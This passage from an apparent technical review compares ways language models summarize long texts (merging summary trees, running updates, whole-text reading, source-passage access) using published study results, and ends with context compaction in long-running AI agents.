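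Updating also neglected the middle of the input. GPT-4o tended either to keep the summary it already had, which was faithful to the first document, or to concentrate on the last one. In three of the datasets, some document positions had no plotted score, apparently because no sentence in the final summaries drew on the documents there.

Most of these inputs needed only four updates, so a running summary can lose material long before the end of a book. The summaries covered the first document well and the middle ones badly, whereas in the constant-rate calculation the first chunk always loses the most. A model that mostly keeps or mostly replaces its summary doesn't lose a fixed share of it at each step, and the first document has the advantage of entering an empty summary.

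### When the order of reading helps

Reading in sequence did better than reading in parallel in *Chain of Agents* (2024). One copy of a model reads the first chunk and passes a message to the next copy, which reads the second chunk and passes on its own message. A final copy writes the answer. On all eight datasets, this method beat two designs in which the copies read their chunks in parallel, including one that arranged the copies in a tree. Two of the datasets involve summarizing meetings or government reports, but most ask questions about a text or a collection of passages.

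The paper attributes the result to communication, since models that read in parallel can't share their findings. A running summary carries earlier findings forward, which was its advantage in the example with the tin and the drink. A question helps here because it defines what each model should look for. A model writing a general summary of a novel has no such guide to which early details to pass on.

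### What an earlier summary contributes

Updating requires the model to both read an earlier summary and rewrite it. In *Write Summary Step-by-Step* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), models saw the earlier summary but did not rewrite it. They read recaps of television episodes one part at a time and added a new passage to the summary after each part.

In one example, the earlier summary says that Stephanie insists she is fit to work after what may have been a small stroke. In the next part, she makes a business decision on instinct and refuses to look at the figures. The summary of this part begins with "However" and describes her as unable to concentrate. Without the earlier passage, the "However" would have nothing to contrast with.

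The researchers first trained BART, a small model by current standards, on these recaps. Its ROUGE-L score was 30.18 when it was given only the new part and 30.75 when it was also given the previous summary. A version that used the previous summary to decide which words of the new part to emphasize scored 31.68. When BART was given the previous part of the recap instead of the summary, it scored 30.60. Chen and colleagues conclude that the summary is more useful, but the 0.15-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of up to 0.23 points. A more cautious reading is that about 90 words of summary helped roughly as much as 600 words of the original.

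In those tests, the previous summary was correct and written by a person. When the best version had to continue from its own earlier output, it still beat BART without any earlier text, by 44.77 to 43.96, and it kept its lead as the texts got longer. Most of the texts had only two to five parts, so this is little evidence of how it would do on a book with 90 chunks. The earlier summary also did not prevent all confusion between characters. In one case, Lydia argues with her new husband, and another man, Stefan, stops her from phoning a lawyer, but the model wrote that she had argued with Stefan.

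In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the previous summary made the new passage better. This weighs against the suggestion in *BookAsSumQA* that updating did worse because a previous summary makes it harder to find the relevant information in the new chunk. The models and texts are very different, but the harm seems more likely to come from repeatedly rewriting and shortening the old summary. Wu and colleagues' trees, where each step uses earlier summaries but doesn't revise them, may therefore get much of the benefit of updating without this harm. However, each step has room for only a few earlier summaries, while a running summary covers the whole story so far.

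### The conditions that favoured each procedure

Merging did better when chunks were small and the final summary had to be short and easy to follow, particularly with models that handled complicated instructions badly. It also did better on material that recurs throughout a book, such as a character's personality. Merging also cost less, since every update has to include the running summary in its input. With GPT-4 and 2,048-token chunks, Chang and colleagues spent $628 summarizing the 100 books by merging and $873 by updating. With Claude 2 and 88,000-token chunks, the costs were almost equal, at $227 and $229.

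Merging can also be much faster. If the leaf summaries don't depend on each other, a model can write all 93 for an average book at the same time, while updates have to happen in order. Adding earlier summaries to the input, as Wu and colleagues did, gives up some of this speed. For condensing search results, Guo and colleagues argue that merging many pairs of passages at once is significantly faster than merging one pair at a time.

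Incremental updating did better than hierarchical merging when readers wanted detail. It also did better when a strong model had to keep track of events and motives in books that weren't too long, and a similar way of reading worked better for answering questions that connect several parts of a text. Updating needed large chunks to match merging in coherence. When the text is still arriving, as in a conversation, an up-to-date summary has to build on the previous one in some way, because there is no complete set of leaf summaries to merge.

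The two methods can also be combined. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, the model reads each chapter together with the running summary, then updates that summary and writes a separate one of the chapter. If the program stores the chapter summaries, a detail that later drops out of the running summary still exists in a summary the model wrote while reading the chapter.

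## Summary trees compared with reading the whole text at once

Hierarchical merging and incremental updating both divide the text. A model with a large enough context window can instead summarize the whole text directly, without relying on earlier summaries. The effect of dividing the text can be measured by having the same model summarize the same text both ways and comparing the quality of the results. Dividing the text may improve the summary, because models often use long inputs badly.

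Almost any novel now fits into a model's context window. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, needed models that could take in a novel of 488,101 tokens. They chose nine models with windows of over 500,000 tokens, including some with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, put the upper limit at a million tokens, though Hicke and colleagues mention windows of millions. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, estimate that *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words, takes up about 600,000 tokens.

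### Whole books in one reading

Hicke and colleagues had the nine models summarize 150 novels, which averaged 147,000 tokens, and compared the results with the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia. Another model matched each sentence of a summary with the chapters it described. This model received one chapter at a time, because giving it a whole novel might have caused the same problems the researchers were looking for. The nine models emphasized the ends of the novels more than the human writers did. The importance of endings alone doesn't explain this difference, since the human writers were summarizing the same novels.

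On four novels that two people had also matched by hand, the model's matching had an F1 score of 80 out of 100, which reflects both missed and false matches. But these mistakes affect both kinds of summary, so they could produce the result only if they affected the two kinds differently.

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on legal cases whose documents often exceed 100,000 tokens in total. The models left out key information more often than they invented information. They were good at simple items such as the filing date, struggled with settlements, and did worse on longer cases. Longer cases also have more to report, so the decline may be only partly due to models overlooking parts of the input.

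Fu and colleagues tested whether having a book's text helps a model summarize it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 classic books, five times from the full text and five times from memory, given only the title and author. The researchers paired every full-text summary with every summary from memory, which made 25 pairs per book, and a model judged which summary in each pair was more complete.

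The full-text summaries won on average, but when Gemini wrote both kinds, the summaries from memory won by 19 to 25 points out of 25 for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although they hadn't reached the output limit. These summaries tended to go through the text chapter by chapter, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the poem had too many chapters. In a tree, the program makes the model summarize every chunk, whereas a model that reads the whole book can stop early.

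The judges saw only the two summaries, not the book, so an invented scene could make a summary look more complete. The models in these three studies are also older than today's leading models, which may miss less of the text.

### Documents read together or separately

In a study presented at the 2025 computational linguistics conference NAACL, Wan and colleagues directly compared reading the whole text at once with both ways of dividing it. Two of their six sets of texts contained research papers, each in five sections, and the other four contained groups of separate documents, such as news stories. The inputs averaged between about 800 and 7,600 words in five of the sets and 88,000 in the sixth.

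Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral) summarized 100 inputs from each of the five shorter sets. For the longest set, Wan and colleagues reused summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In most of the shorter sets, the models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last ones. But one of the Mixtral models favoured the beginning, and Gemini did best on the middle of the longest inputs.

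To test the effect of position, the researchers moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end of the input and had GPT-4o summarize it again. They left out one set of news stories because it had no reference summaries to measure importance by. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that the text supported.

| Texts | Average words | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
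|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research papers | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News stories | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Groups of research articles | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle, which was true for the news stories and the groups of articles. For both sets of papers, however, the middle was the best position. In the longest inputs, the beginning was worst and the end was by far the best. Some of the differences are also tiny, and with about 700 summary sentences per set, chance alone could move a score near 91 by a point.

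The comparison with divided texts was narrower, because the researchers tested only GPT-4o and left out the longest inputs. For hierarchical merging, GPT-4o joined the summaries either two at a time or all at once. Both ways of dividing the text did worse than the single reading on all five sets. Wan and colleagues plot these scores by document position, which shows the direction of the difference better than its size. The single reading's overall scores are in the table's original-order column, and are about 91 or 92 for three of these sets and 70 for a fourth.

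The result therefore covers one model from 2024, GPT-4o, and inputs that didn't need to be split. Even the longest input filled less than a tenth of the model's 128,000-token window, so reading it all at once raised few of the problems that very long texts cause.

The scores also come from MiniCheck, a small model that is weak at checking whether summaries are faithful. Wan and colleagues tested it against human judgments using balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of faithful and unfaithful summaries that it labels correctly. MiniCheck averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. On one of the five test sets, which consists of conflicting news stories, it scored only 49%.

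The researchers' use of MiniCheck may also put merging at a disadvantage, because each sentence's score depended only on the document that supported it best. A sentence that correctly combines two documents may not get full support from either, and merging probably produces more such sentences. The researchers also say they did not tune their prompts rigorously.

### How longer texts could favour dividing

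Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, argue that the result should reverse for long enough texts. They assume that the loss from a single reading grows faster than the length of the text, while the loss from dividing it grows at most in proportion to the length. If so, dividing the text always loses less information beyond some length.

They define loss as −log ρ, where ρ is the share of the ideal score that a method achieves. Suppose that for a text of *T* × 10,000 tokens, a single reading has a loss of 0.01*T*² and a divided reading has a loss of 0.05*T*. At 20,000 tokens, the single reading achieves 96% of the ideal score and the divided one 90%. At 50,000 tokens, both achieve 78%, and at 100,000, the single reading achieves 37% and the divided one 61%.

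In experiments with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, weaker models that worked on chunks often beat a stronger model that read the whole text at once. Most models got worse as the text grew on two search tasks, finding a stored value and finding a particular number. On the first task, their accuracy fell quickly beyond a few tens of thousands of tokens.

The proof doesn't establish where the two curves cross, and the models date from 2024, so current ones may reach that point only with much longer texts. They may never reach it if the score of a single reading levels off above zero, because its loss then has an upper limit and can't keep growing faster than the text. One of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested had already levelled off near the score for guessing.

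*ChunkRank* (2026), a more recent study of question answering, favours the single reading. When documents fit into Claude Haiku 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, dividing them gave no advantage in accuracy or cost. The single reading did better on HotpotQA, whose questions each need evidence from several places. But these documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into pieces of at most 256 tokens, so they caution against generalizing. Their program also took the first answer that any piece yielded, while a summary tree has a merging step that could combine the evidence.

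### Telling neglect from loss in a tree

Suppose the summary of the boat story leaves out the tea tin. A model that read the whole story at once could have connected the page where Ines hides the key with the page where the tin clears Tomas, because it had both. A model using a summary tree may never have had both pages in the same step.

A tree keeps its intermediate summaries, so you can look for the tin in the leaf summary of the first chunk and then in each summary above it. The first one without the tin shows where it disappeared. A merge can also miss part of its input, because that input may be a long row of summaries. If the tin is in a merge's input but not in its output, you can move the leaf summary that mentions it to another place in the row and run the merge again.

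A single reading produces no intermediate summaries to check, so the only way to test it is to change the input. With a group of news stories, you can change the order, as Wan and colleagues did. Reordering a novel changes the story, so it makes more sense to remove chapters that have nothing to do with the key. If the tin then appears in the summary, the model may have overlooked it before, or fewer other details may now be competing for space. Shortening the summary in proportion to the text would help to distinguish these explanations.

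Asking the model where Ines hid the key while the whole book is in its window instead tests whether it can find a detail. Hicke and colleagues point out that recent models are very good at finding a short passage hidden in a long text, but may still fail to connect information from across the text. A model could answer "in a tea tin" and still fail to identify the tin as important.

Neglect of the middle is also hard to fix with instructions. When Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents, it often didn't. On the medical papers, its summaries were most faithful to the middle when it was told to focus on the beginning.

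Xu and colleagues divide the loss in a tree further. In their framework, the share of the ideal score that a divided reading achieves is a product of three factors:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

Suppose an ideal summary scores 100. The best possible merge of the best possible leaf summaries scores 90, so ρ_task, the factor for the division itself, is 0.9. The merging model scores 72 when given those same leaf summaries, so ρ_aggregator is 72/90, or 0.8. It scores 54 with its own leaf summaries, so ρ_model is 54/72, or 0.75. The product of the three factors is 0.54. Nobody can write perfect leaf summaries, but an experimenter could estimate ρ_model by replacing the model's leaf summaries with careful human ones.

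A better model can raise the second and third factors but not the first, which depends on what each leaf step has to return. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks is to find the second-smallest number in a long text. The merge may not receive the right answer if each leaf step returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, but it always does if each returns the two smallest. There is no such simple rule for keeping details like the tea tin.

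### Invented causes and scrambled events

A model that has the whole text may still assert a hallucinated link or overlook one, even though it has every page it needs to avoid the mistake. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in summaries of Chinese and English fiction, using texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries contain one or more of eight types of error, including false causes, events in the wrong order and wrong relationships between characters.

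GPT-4o and two smaller models made some of the errors naturally while writing summaries. The researchers had other models plant the rest so that no type of error would be rare. The benchmark therefore measures only how often models notice such errors, not how often they make them.

Errors in causes and in the order of events were the hardest to notice. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the ordering errors. Automatic judges are therefore likely to miss many of the errors that can arise from connecting separate summaries in a merge.

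In one novel, an emperor's general takes 70,000 soldiers to a distant war, and the emperor leads 40,000 others against a rebellious prince. A summary credited the 70,000 with putting down the rebellion. DeepSeek V4 gave this summary full marks even though it had the text in its input. In another case, a narrator kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years, but the summary attributed this to Su Qin, who only appears in a later chapter.

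The researchers found that detection generally got worse with length, but not for every model. Between the shortest and longest texts, balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 78.5% to 74% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 78.5% to 83% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With only 100 summaries at the greatest length, the margin of error is about eight points either way. An earlier dataset of errors in book summaries, FABLES (Kim and colleagues, 2024), also has texts of about 100,000 tokens, but they are mostly of similar length, so it can't be used to measure how detection changes with length.

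In one test, the researchers also divided the checking by cutting each summary into short pieces. A model compared each piece with the part of the text it seemed to describe, then rechecked any piece that failed against the whole text. A summary passed only if every piece passed.

With the longest texts, DeepSeek V3 passed 98% of the faithful summaries when it judged them whole and 8% when it judged them in pieces. Errors compound here too, because a false alarm on any piece fails the whole summary. If a faithful summary has 20 pieces and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the summary passes about 12% of the time. GPT-5.2, which made fewer mistakes per piece, did about equally well both ways.

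*LongNovel* also has some indirect evidence for merging. For 212 of the test summaries, people summarized each section of the text, and a model then compressed the joined summaries. After automatic checks and some human revision, the researchers used these as examples of faithful summaries. This suggests that merging doesn't have to add serious errors when the leaf summaries are good and someone checks the result.

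### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison uses the same model for both methods. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of press releases about German court decisions, models with large context windows such as GPT-4o read a whole decision at once, while smaller models had to merge summaries, so any difference in quality could come from the model or from the procedure. Xu and colleagues also used different models, comparing a weak one that read the text in chunks with a strong one that read it whole. The weaker model makes the success of dividing the text more impressive, but their divided system also included a planning model that could revise the prompts using practice examples.

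Both methods also have to summarize the same source text, which rules out single readings of a truncated text, such as the baseline Ou and Lapata used. The text should be new to the model, because a good summary written from memory would hide the weaknesses of either method.

When no length is set, the summaries can differ greatly in size. Hicke and colleagues asked for as many paragraphs as needed, and GPT-5.4 wrote 1,187 tokens on average while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 451. A longer summary can cover more of the book, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong.

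Total computation is the hardest to equalize. For five documents, a single reading takes one call to the model, incremental updating takes five, and merging takes six if one step joins all the summaries or nine if each step joins two. More calls can still take less computation, because part of the work grows with the square of the input's length. For that part, reading a book in 200 equal chunks takes 200 × (1/200)², or 1/200, of the computation needed to read it whole. A fair test could allow both methods the same total computation. The tree could then use what it saves to produce several versions of the summary, with the text cut in different places for each.

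Wan and colleagues come closest to these conditions, with the same model and texts for every method, but they did not give each method the same amount of computation. Chang and colleagues also kept the model and books the same when they gave Claude 2 larger chunks, but an average book still needed three chunks. The studies from 2026 make other comparisons. Hicke and colleagues compare summaries made in a single reading with human-written summaries, and Fu and colleagues compare single-reading summaries with summaries written from memory. *ChunkRank* is about answering questions.

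A direct comparison of the two methods with a current model would need recently published novels, a fixed summary length and an equal budget for each. It would also need judges who had read the books, because even GPT-5.2, when given the full text, missed nearly two-thirds of the errors in the order of events.

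## Giving the merging step access to the source text

A merging step can attribute the wreck to Tomas because its input contains no page about the storm. One remedy is to add some of the source text to that input. Wu and colleagues wanted the people judging their summaries to be able to consult the book, and Ou and Lapata gave the merging model similar access to the source text.

Ou and Lapata tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 151 US federal court cases and 194 books from after 2022. The cases averaged 156,000 tokens and the books 133,000, and each text came with an expert's summary. The models could take in 128,000 tokens, but Ou and Lapata limited both the chunks and the merging inputs to 8,000 tokens so that every text would need several merges. With this limit, a book of average length has 17 chunks.

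### Three ways of choosing passages

For each chunk, the program keeps passages from the original text that together are about as long as a summary. Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing these passages.

In extraction, a separate program called MemSum picks up to 20 important sentences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 chunks for each kind of text, using summaries by the 70-billion-parameter model as the target, so it learned to pick sentences that match the content that model would include in a summary.

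In retrieval, the program cuts the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and uses the chunk's summary as a search query. It keeps the passages that share the most distinctive words with the summary.

In the citation method, the program numbers the passages, and the model has to cite a passage by number after each sentence of its summary. The program keeps the passages with the most citations and breaks ties in favour of parts of the chunk that it hasn't covered yet.

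All three could help with the storm. If a leaf summary reports that the boat was wrecked on the rocks, a search for those words will probably find the storm passage, which gives the merging step the true cause. The tea tin is harder to recover because the summary of the first chunk mentions only the quarrel. Retrieval therefore finds the quarrel again, and citation can't point to a page that no summary sentence draws on. Extraction doesn't depend on the summary, but MemSum would have to select the sentence about the tin without information about how the book ends.

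Each merge also selects only from the passages kept at the level below, so a passage dropped early is unavailable to later merges, just as a detail left out of a summary would be. If the program keeps 12 of the 80 passages in each chunk and merges six chunks at a time, which roughly fits the stated lengths, the last merge chooses from 36 of the book's roughly 1,330 passages, or less than 3%.

### Supporting the summaries or replacing them

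Ou and Lapata used the passages in two ways. In the "support" versions, the model receives both the summaries and the passages, with instructions to take the gist only from the summaries and use the passages for proofreading. In the "replace" versions, the model writes the final summary from the passages alone.

Their main measure, PRISMA, compares a summary with the expert's. GPT-4o-mini splits both into single facts. Precision *P* is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and recall *R* is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary contains. The score combines them:

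PRISMA = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Two other measures, AlignScore and SummaC, compare the summary with the source text instead. The table gives the larger model's results on books.

| Method | Precision | Recall | PRISMA | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 59.4 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 57.8 | 39.1 |
| Support, extracted passages | 57.2 | 37.9 | 45.6 | 58.5 | 37.6 |
| Support, retrieved passages | 60.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 38.7 |
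| Support, cited passages | 52.7 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 57.0 | 37.8 |
| Replace, extracted passages | 45.1 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 | 41.6 |
| Replace, retrieved passages | 40.7 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| Replace, cited passages | 21.5 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Replacement did best on the source-based measures and far worse on PRISMA. A sentence that repeats a line of dialogue agrees perfectly with the source text, however trivial the line is, and leaving out a murder does not lower the score on either source-based measure. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries often focused on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A hundred-word excerpt can cover a single event, while a summary of the same length covers several.

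Raising the merging limit to 32,000 tokens for the smaller model increased the PRISMA score of replacement by retrieved passages from 23.3 to 27.9. This was still below the 37.8 that plain merging scored with a limit of 8,000.

Replacement did much less harm to the court cases than to the books. With the larger model and extracted passages, PRISMA fell by 5.5 points for the cases and 18.7 for the books, probably because a court document often states its outcome in a sentence that makes sense alone, while a novel spreads an event over several pages.

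The gain from supporting the summaries with extracted passages came entirely from recall, which rose by 5.2 points while precision fell by 2.2. This is odd, because the model was supposed to use the passages only for proofreading. The source-based measures hardly changed. The extracted sentences seem to have influenced what the model included more than they corrected its mistakes. The fall in precision doesn't show that the summaries became less faithful, though, because a true fact also counts against precision if the expert left it out.

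Model size mattered at least as much as access to the source text. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised plain merging's score on books by 4.4 points. Adding extracted passages raised scores by 1.4 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger one.

### One book checked by hand

Because automatic measures can disagree this much, Ou and Lapata also checked the larger model's summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. They split each summary into claims and compared every claim with the book. With plain merging, the book supported 26 of the summary's 44 claims (59.1%) and contradicted 12. When merging used extracted passages as support, the book supported 24 of 33 claims (72.7%) and contradicted 6.

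This result is encouraging, but it comes from one book and 77 claims. Even if the claims were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The more faithful summary also leaves out the solution to the mystery. The novel is about Nash, a police chief recovering from a shooting. The gunman is Tate Dilton, an officer from his own department, who later helps to hold Nash's girlfriend Lina captive in a barn. The summary from plain merging includes all of this, and the book supported 11 of its 15 claims about the kidnapping and rescue. The summary with supporting passages doesn't mention Dilton or the barn. This book may be unusual, since adding supporting passages raised recall on average.

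The summary made by replacement did worst, with 21 of 43 claims supported. One of its false claims was that Nash "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", which in the novel is presumably a joke about his charm. Later in the summary, a private security team deals with the threats posed by Nash and the criminal Duncan Hugo. So a model can hallucinate a link even when it works from the book's own sentences, if the surrounding pages are missing. Averaged over all the books, this method still had a slightly higher AlignScore than plain merging, which is a reason to distrust the metric here.

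### Whether merging amplifies hallucinations

Ou and Lapata assume that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, but their experiment compares final summaries, so it doesn't show this directly. Measuring amplification would require checking the summaries at every level against the source text and separating new false claims from inherited ones.

Their comparison with a single reading is weak evidence that merging makes earlier errors worse. With the smaller model, plain merging scored 4.9 points lower than a single reading on AlignScore for books and 6.4 points lower for court cases. With the larger model, the gaps were 0.1 and 1.3 points, and SummaC showed no disadvantage for merging with either model. The single reading also used a truncated text when the original was too long. And a lower score for merging could mean that each merge adds new errors without making the old ones worse.

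Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tracked errors from one level to the next in *RAPTOR*, a system that answers questions using a tree of summaries. They checked 150 summaries by GPT-3.5 and found hallucinations in six, or 4%. In one, the model described two women as sisters, although the text it was summarizing did not state this. None of the six errors appeared in higher-level summaries.

Six cases are too few to rule out compounding. Even if 40% of errors passed into the next summary, there would be about a 5% chance that none of these six did. Most of these errors were also minor, and the next summary is more likely to drop a minor detail than a false claim about a major event.

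### References from a summary to its source

Ou and Lapata found citations the least effective way of choosing passages. With the larger model, merging with cited passages scored 40.8 on books, lower than merging without any passages. Citations do take up only a few tokens, and they could let a later step or a reader go straight to the right page.

Asking for citations may itself have made the summaries worse. In another version, where the model had to cite its input at every step but received no supporting passages, the PRISMA score on books was 38.8, compared with 42.2 for plain merging. The researchers report that the complex instructions make accurate citations hard to generate. This may well be easier for newer models.

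The citations in that version don't lead back to the book either. The program removes the old citations and renumbers the summaries before each merge, so a citation in the final summary points to another summary. Citations are useful for checking only if they keep pointing to the source text through every merge.

A summary can cite the right pages and still make a claim they don't support. Suppose the merging step produces "After the quarrel, Tomas wrecks the boat" and cites the pages describing the quarrel and the wreck. Both pages are relevant, but neither shows that Tomas wrecked the boat. A checker who only confirms that each page mentions the right event will miss the invented link between Tomas and the wreck.

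### Searching every level at once

Another option is to keep all the levels and let a later step choose among them. Sarthi and colleagues build RAPTOR's tree from chunks of about 100 tokens. The program groups chunks with similar meanings, wherever they are in the text, and a chunk can belong to several groups. GPT-3.5 summarizes each group, and the program then repeats the process on the summaries.

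Grouping chunks by meaning could put the first mention of the tea tin and its return near the end in the same merge, before either has been rewritten several times. The measured benefit was small. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions was 56.6% with groups of similar chunks and 55.8% with groups of neighbouring ones.

When someone asks a question, the program finds the texts closest to it in meaning and passes them to a model that writes the answer. Sarthi and colleagues compared two ways of searching. One picks the closest of the top summaries, then the closest of the texts directly below those, and so on down to the chunks. The other pools the chunks and all the summaries and takes the closest texts until it reaches a length limit. On 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the single pool consistently did better, and a limit of 2,000 tokens worked best.

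They explain that descending the tree returns a fixed mix of general and detailed texts, whatever the question. Searching the whole pool can return mostly chunks for a question about a detail and mostly summaries for a question about a theme.

Omissions probably matter too. If someone asks where Ines hid the key and the summary above the first chapter mentions only the quarrel, a search from the top may follow another branch and miss the page with the tin. If the search chooses the right branch 80% of the time at each of three levels, it reaches the right page only 51% of the time. A search of the pool compares the question with that page directly, so an omission in a higher summary can't hide it.

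Access to the source text seems to account for most of RAPTOR's advantage over Wu and colleagues' trees. On NarrativeQA, with the same answering model, Wu and colleagues' summaries scored 21.6 on ROUGE-L and RAPTOR scored 30.9. Searching only the original chunks, without any summaries, scored 29.3.

Summaries can still contain information that a few chunks lack. Sarthi and colleagues asked GPT-4 how Cinderella finds her happy ending in a 1,500-word version of the story. A search of the chunks returned passages about her dress and the clock, and GPT-4 replied that it couldn't tell from these. RAPTOR also returned a summary in which the Prince finds the owner of the glass slipper, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

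In tests on five other stories, searching all levels did better than searching only the chunks on three and worse on two. The percentages are consistent with 17 to 19 questions per story, which would mean 67 correct answers out of 92 with all levels and 62 with the chunks alone. That difference is too small to be strong evidence for either method.

### Which questions benefit from summaries

If answers depend mostly on the chunks, some questions may not need a summary tree. Luo, Jian and colleagues tested this in *DTCRS* (ACL 2025) with a system in which a model first decides whether a question needs information from several sections. If it does, the system builds a tree for that question. Otherwise, it searches only the chunks.

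They conclude that recursive summaries don't help, and may even hurt, on yes-or-no questions and on extractive questions, whose answers can be copied from the text. Their results with GPT-4o-mini on QASPER only partly support this. The table gives F1 scores. "Abstractive" questions are those whose answers must be put together in new words.

| Method | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
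| Search of the chunks only | 29.6 | 13.0 | 86.3 |
| A tree for every question | 28.0 | 22.9 | 90.1 |
| A tree only when the model asks for one | 41.3 | 23.6 | 88.2 |

Building a tree for every question slightly lowered the extractive score but raised the yes-or-no score by 3.8 points. A second model, from DeepSeek, showed the same pattern. The large gain on abstractive questions is the clearest result, which makes sense because those answers may have to draw on several sections.

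The extractive score in the last row is puzzling because the system reaches 41.3 by choosing between two methods that score 29.6 and 28.0. This is possible if the two methods succeed on different questions and the model nearly always picks the right one, but Luo and colleagues don't show that it does. I would rely more on the comparison between the first two rows than on the exact benefit of choosing between methods.

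On NarrativeQA, where they consider most questions simple and extractive, adding summaries didn't help. Searching the chunks scored 26.5 on ROUGE-L, RAPTOR 25.0 and the new system 26.0. Sarthi and colleagues had found a small benefit on the same dataset with a different answering model, so the effect of adding summaries may depend on the answering model.

### Readers who open the lower levels

People can use the lower levels too. *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface for recorded interviews and podcasts. It shows a column of short summaries, and clicking one opens a medium summary, a long summary, the automatic transcript and the audio for the same part of the recording.

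In the user study, 72% of the short summaries were accurate, but with the other levels available, users could recover their understanding of 98% of them. On average, users understood a recording in 27% of its playing time. The summarizing model is now five years old, so the 72% is out of date. The recovery depends more on the interface than on the model, so it should carry over to better models.

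In an early test, the model merged a speaker's points into a claim she had rejected. She had said at an event on diversity that she had often heard there was no Black or Latin talent for certain roles, and then insisted that "the talent is out there". The model wrote that there was no such talent, an error that is clear from the transcript.

The transcript can be wrong as well. In an interview about the restaurant chain Chipotle, the speech recognition program turned "mise-en-place", a kitchen term for preparing ingredients, into "knees in place". Every summary based on that line contains the mistake, and correcting it requires the audio, so the original needs to be kept even when there are several levels of summary.

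A reader also needs a reason to check the source. "Knees in place" is obviously wrong, but a reader might accept the false claim about talent because it reads fluently, and an omission gives no sign that anything is missing.

### What the access costs

Supporting passages make each merge longer, which Ou and Lapata list as a limitation. The total amount the model reads rises by a smaller proportion, because most of the reading happens at the bottom of the tree. Suppose that each summary of an average book has 1,180 tokens, like the expert summaries, and that each comes with passages of the same length. The model then reads about 157,000 tokens with plain merging and 180,000 with supporting passages, an increase of 15%.

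Source passages can protect a summary from errors during a merge, but they can also make an extra round of merging necessary. If the passages count towards the limit of 8,000 tokens, each merge has room for three summaries instead of six. The 17 leaf summaries then need three rounds of merging instead of two, so each detail is rewritten one more time.

Giving every merge all the source text below it would remove the need to choose passages, but the model would have to read the whole book once at each level. A tree of height 2 would require three full readings. The last merge would also need a context window large enough for the whole book, and a model with such a window could summarize the book directly.

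Searching a stored tree takes little compute by comparison, because each question needs only about 2,000 tokens of context. Sarthi and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to build a tree grows in proportion to the length of the text. Their summaries were on average 28% as long as the text they summarized. If each level is 28% as long as the one below and no chunk belongs to two groups, the model reads about 1.4 times the length of the text in total to build the tree.

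A tree made for a single question can't spread its build time across many questions. Luo and colleagues took 41 seconds to build one of theirs, not counting preparation, compared with 214 seconds for RAPTOR's. But RAPTOR's tree can serve any number of questions, so it takes less time overall once six or more questions need a tree.

### The passages still have to be chosen

RAPTOR chooses its passages after someone has asked a question, so a question about the key can retrieve the passage about the tin. Ou and Lapata's program chooses them while it is still summarizing, using only the chunk and its summary. Access to the source text therefore helps most with claims the summary already makes, and least with details whose importance becomes clear only later.

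Their retrieval method could be changed to recover some of these details. The program searches for passages only within the chunk that a summary covers, or among the passages it has already kept. If it searched the whole book with each summary instead, the merging step could retrieve earlier passages about the tin after a late revelation, as a model that chose its own subtasks could. The search would still fail if the late chapter says only that Tomas "could not have known where it was", without naming the tin.

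## Running summaries in AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and receives each result as new text. On a task that takes hours, the history of actions and results outgrows the model's context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, called context compaction. The model summarizes its work so far, then the program discards the history and continues from the summary.

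```
def run_agent(task):
    context = [task]
    while not finished(context):
        action = choose_action(context)
        result = carry_out(action)
        context += [action, result]
        if length(context) > THRESHOLD:
            context = [summarize(context)]
```

Each later compaction is incremental updating, because it starts from the previous summary and adds the agent's recent work instead of the next chunk of a book. But an agent's summary affects what it reads next, through `choose_action`, whereas a novel's next chapter is the same whatever the running summary contains.

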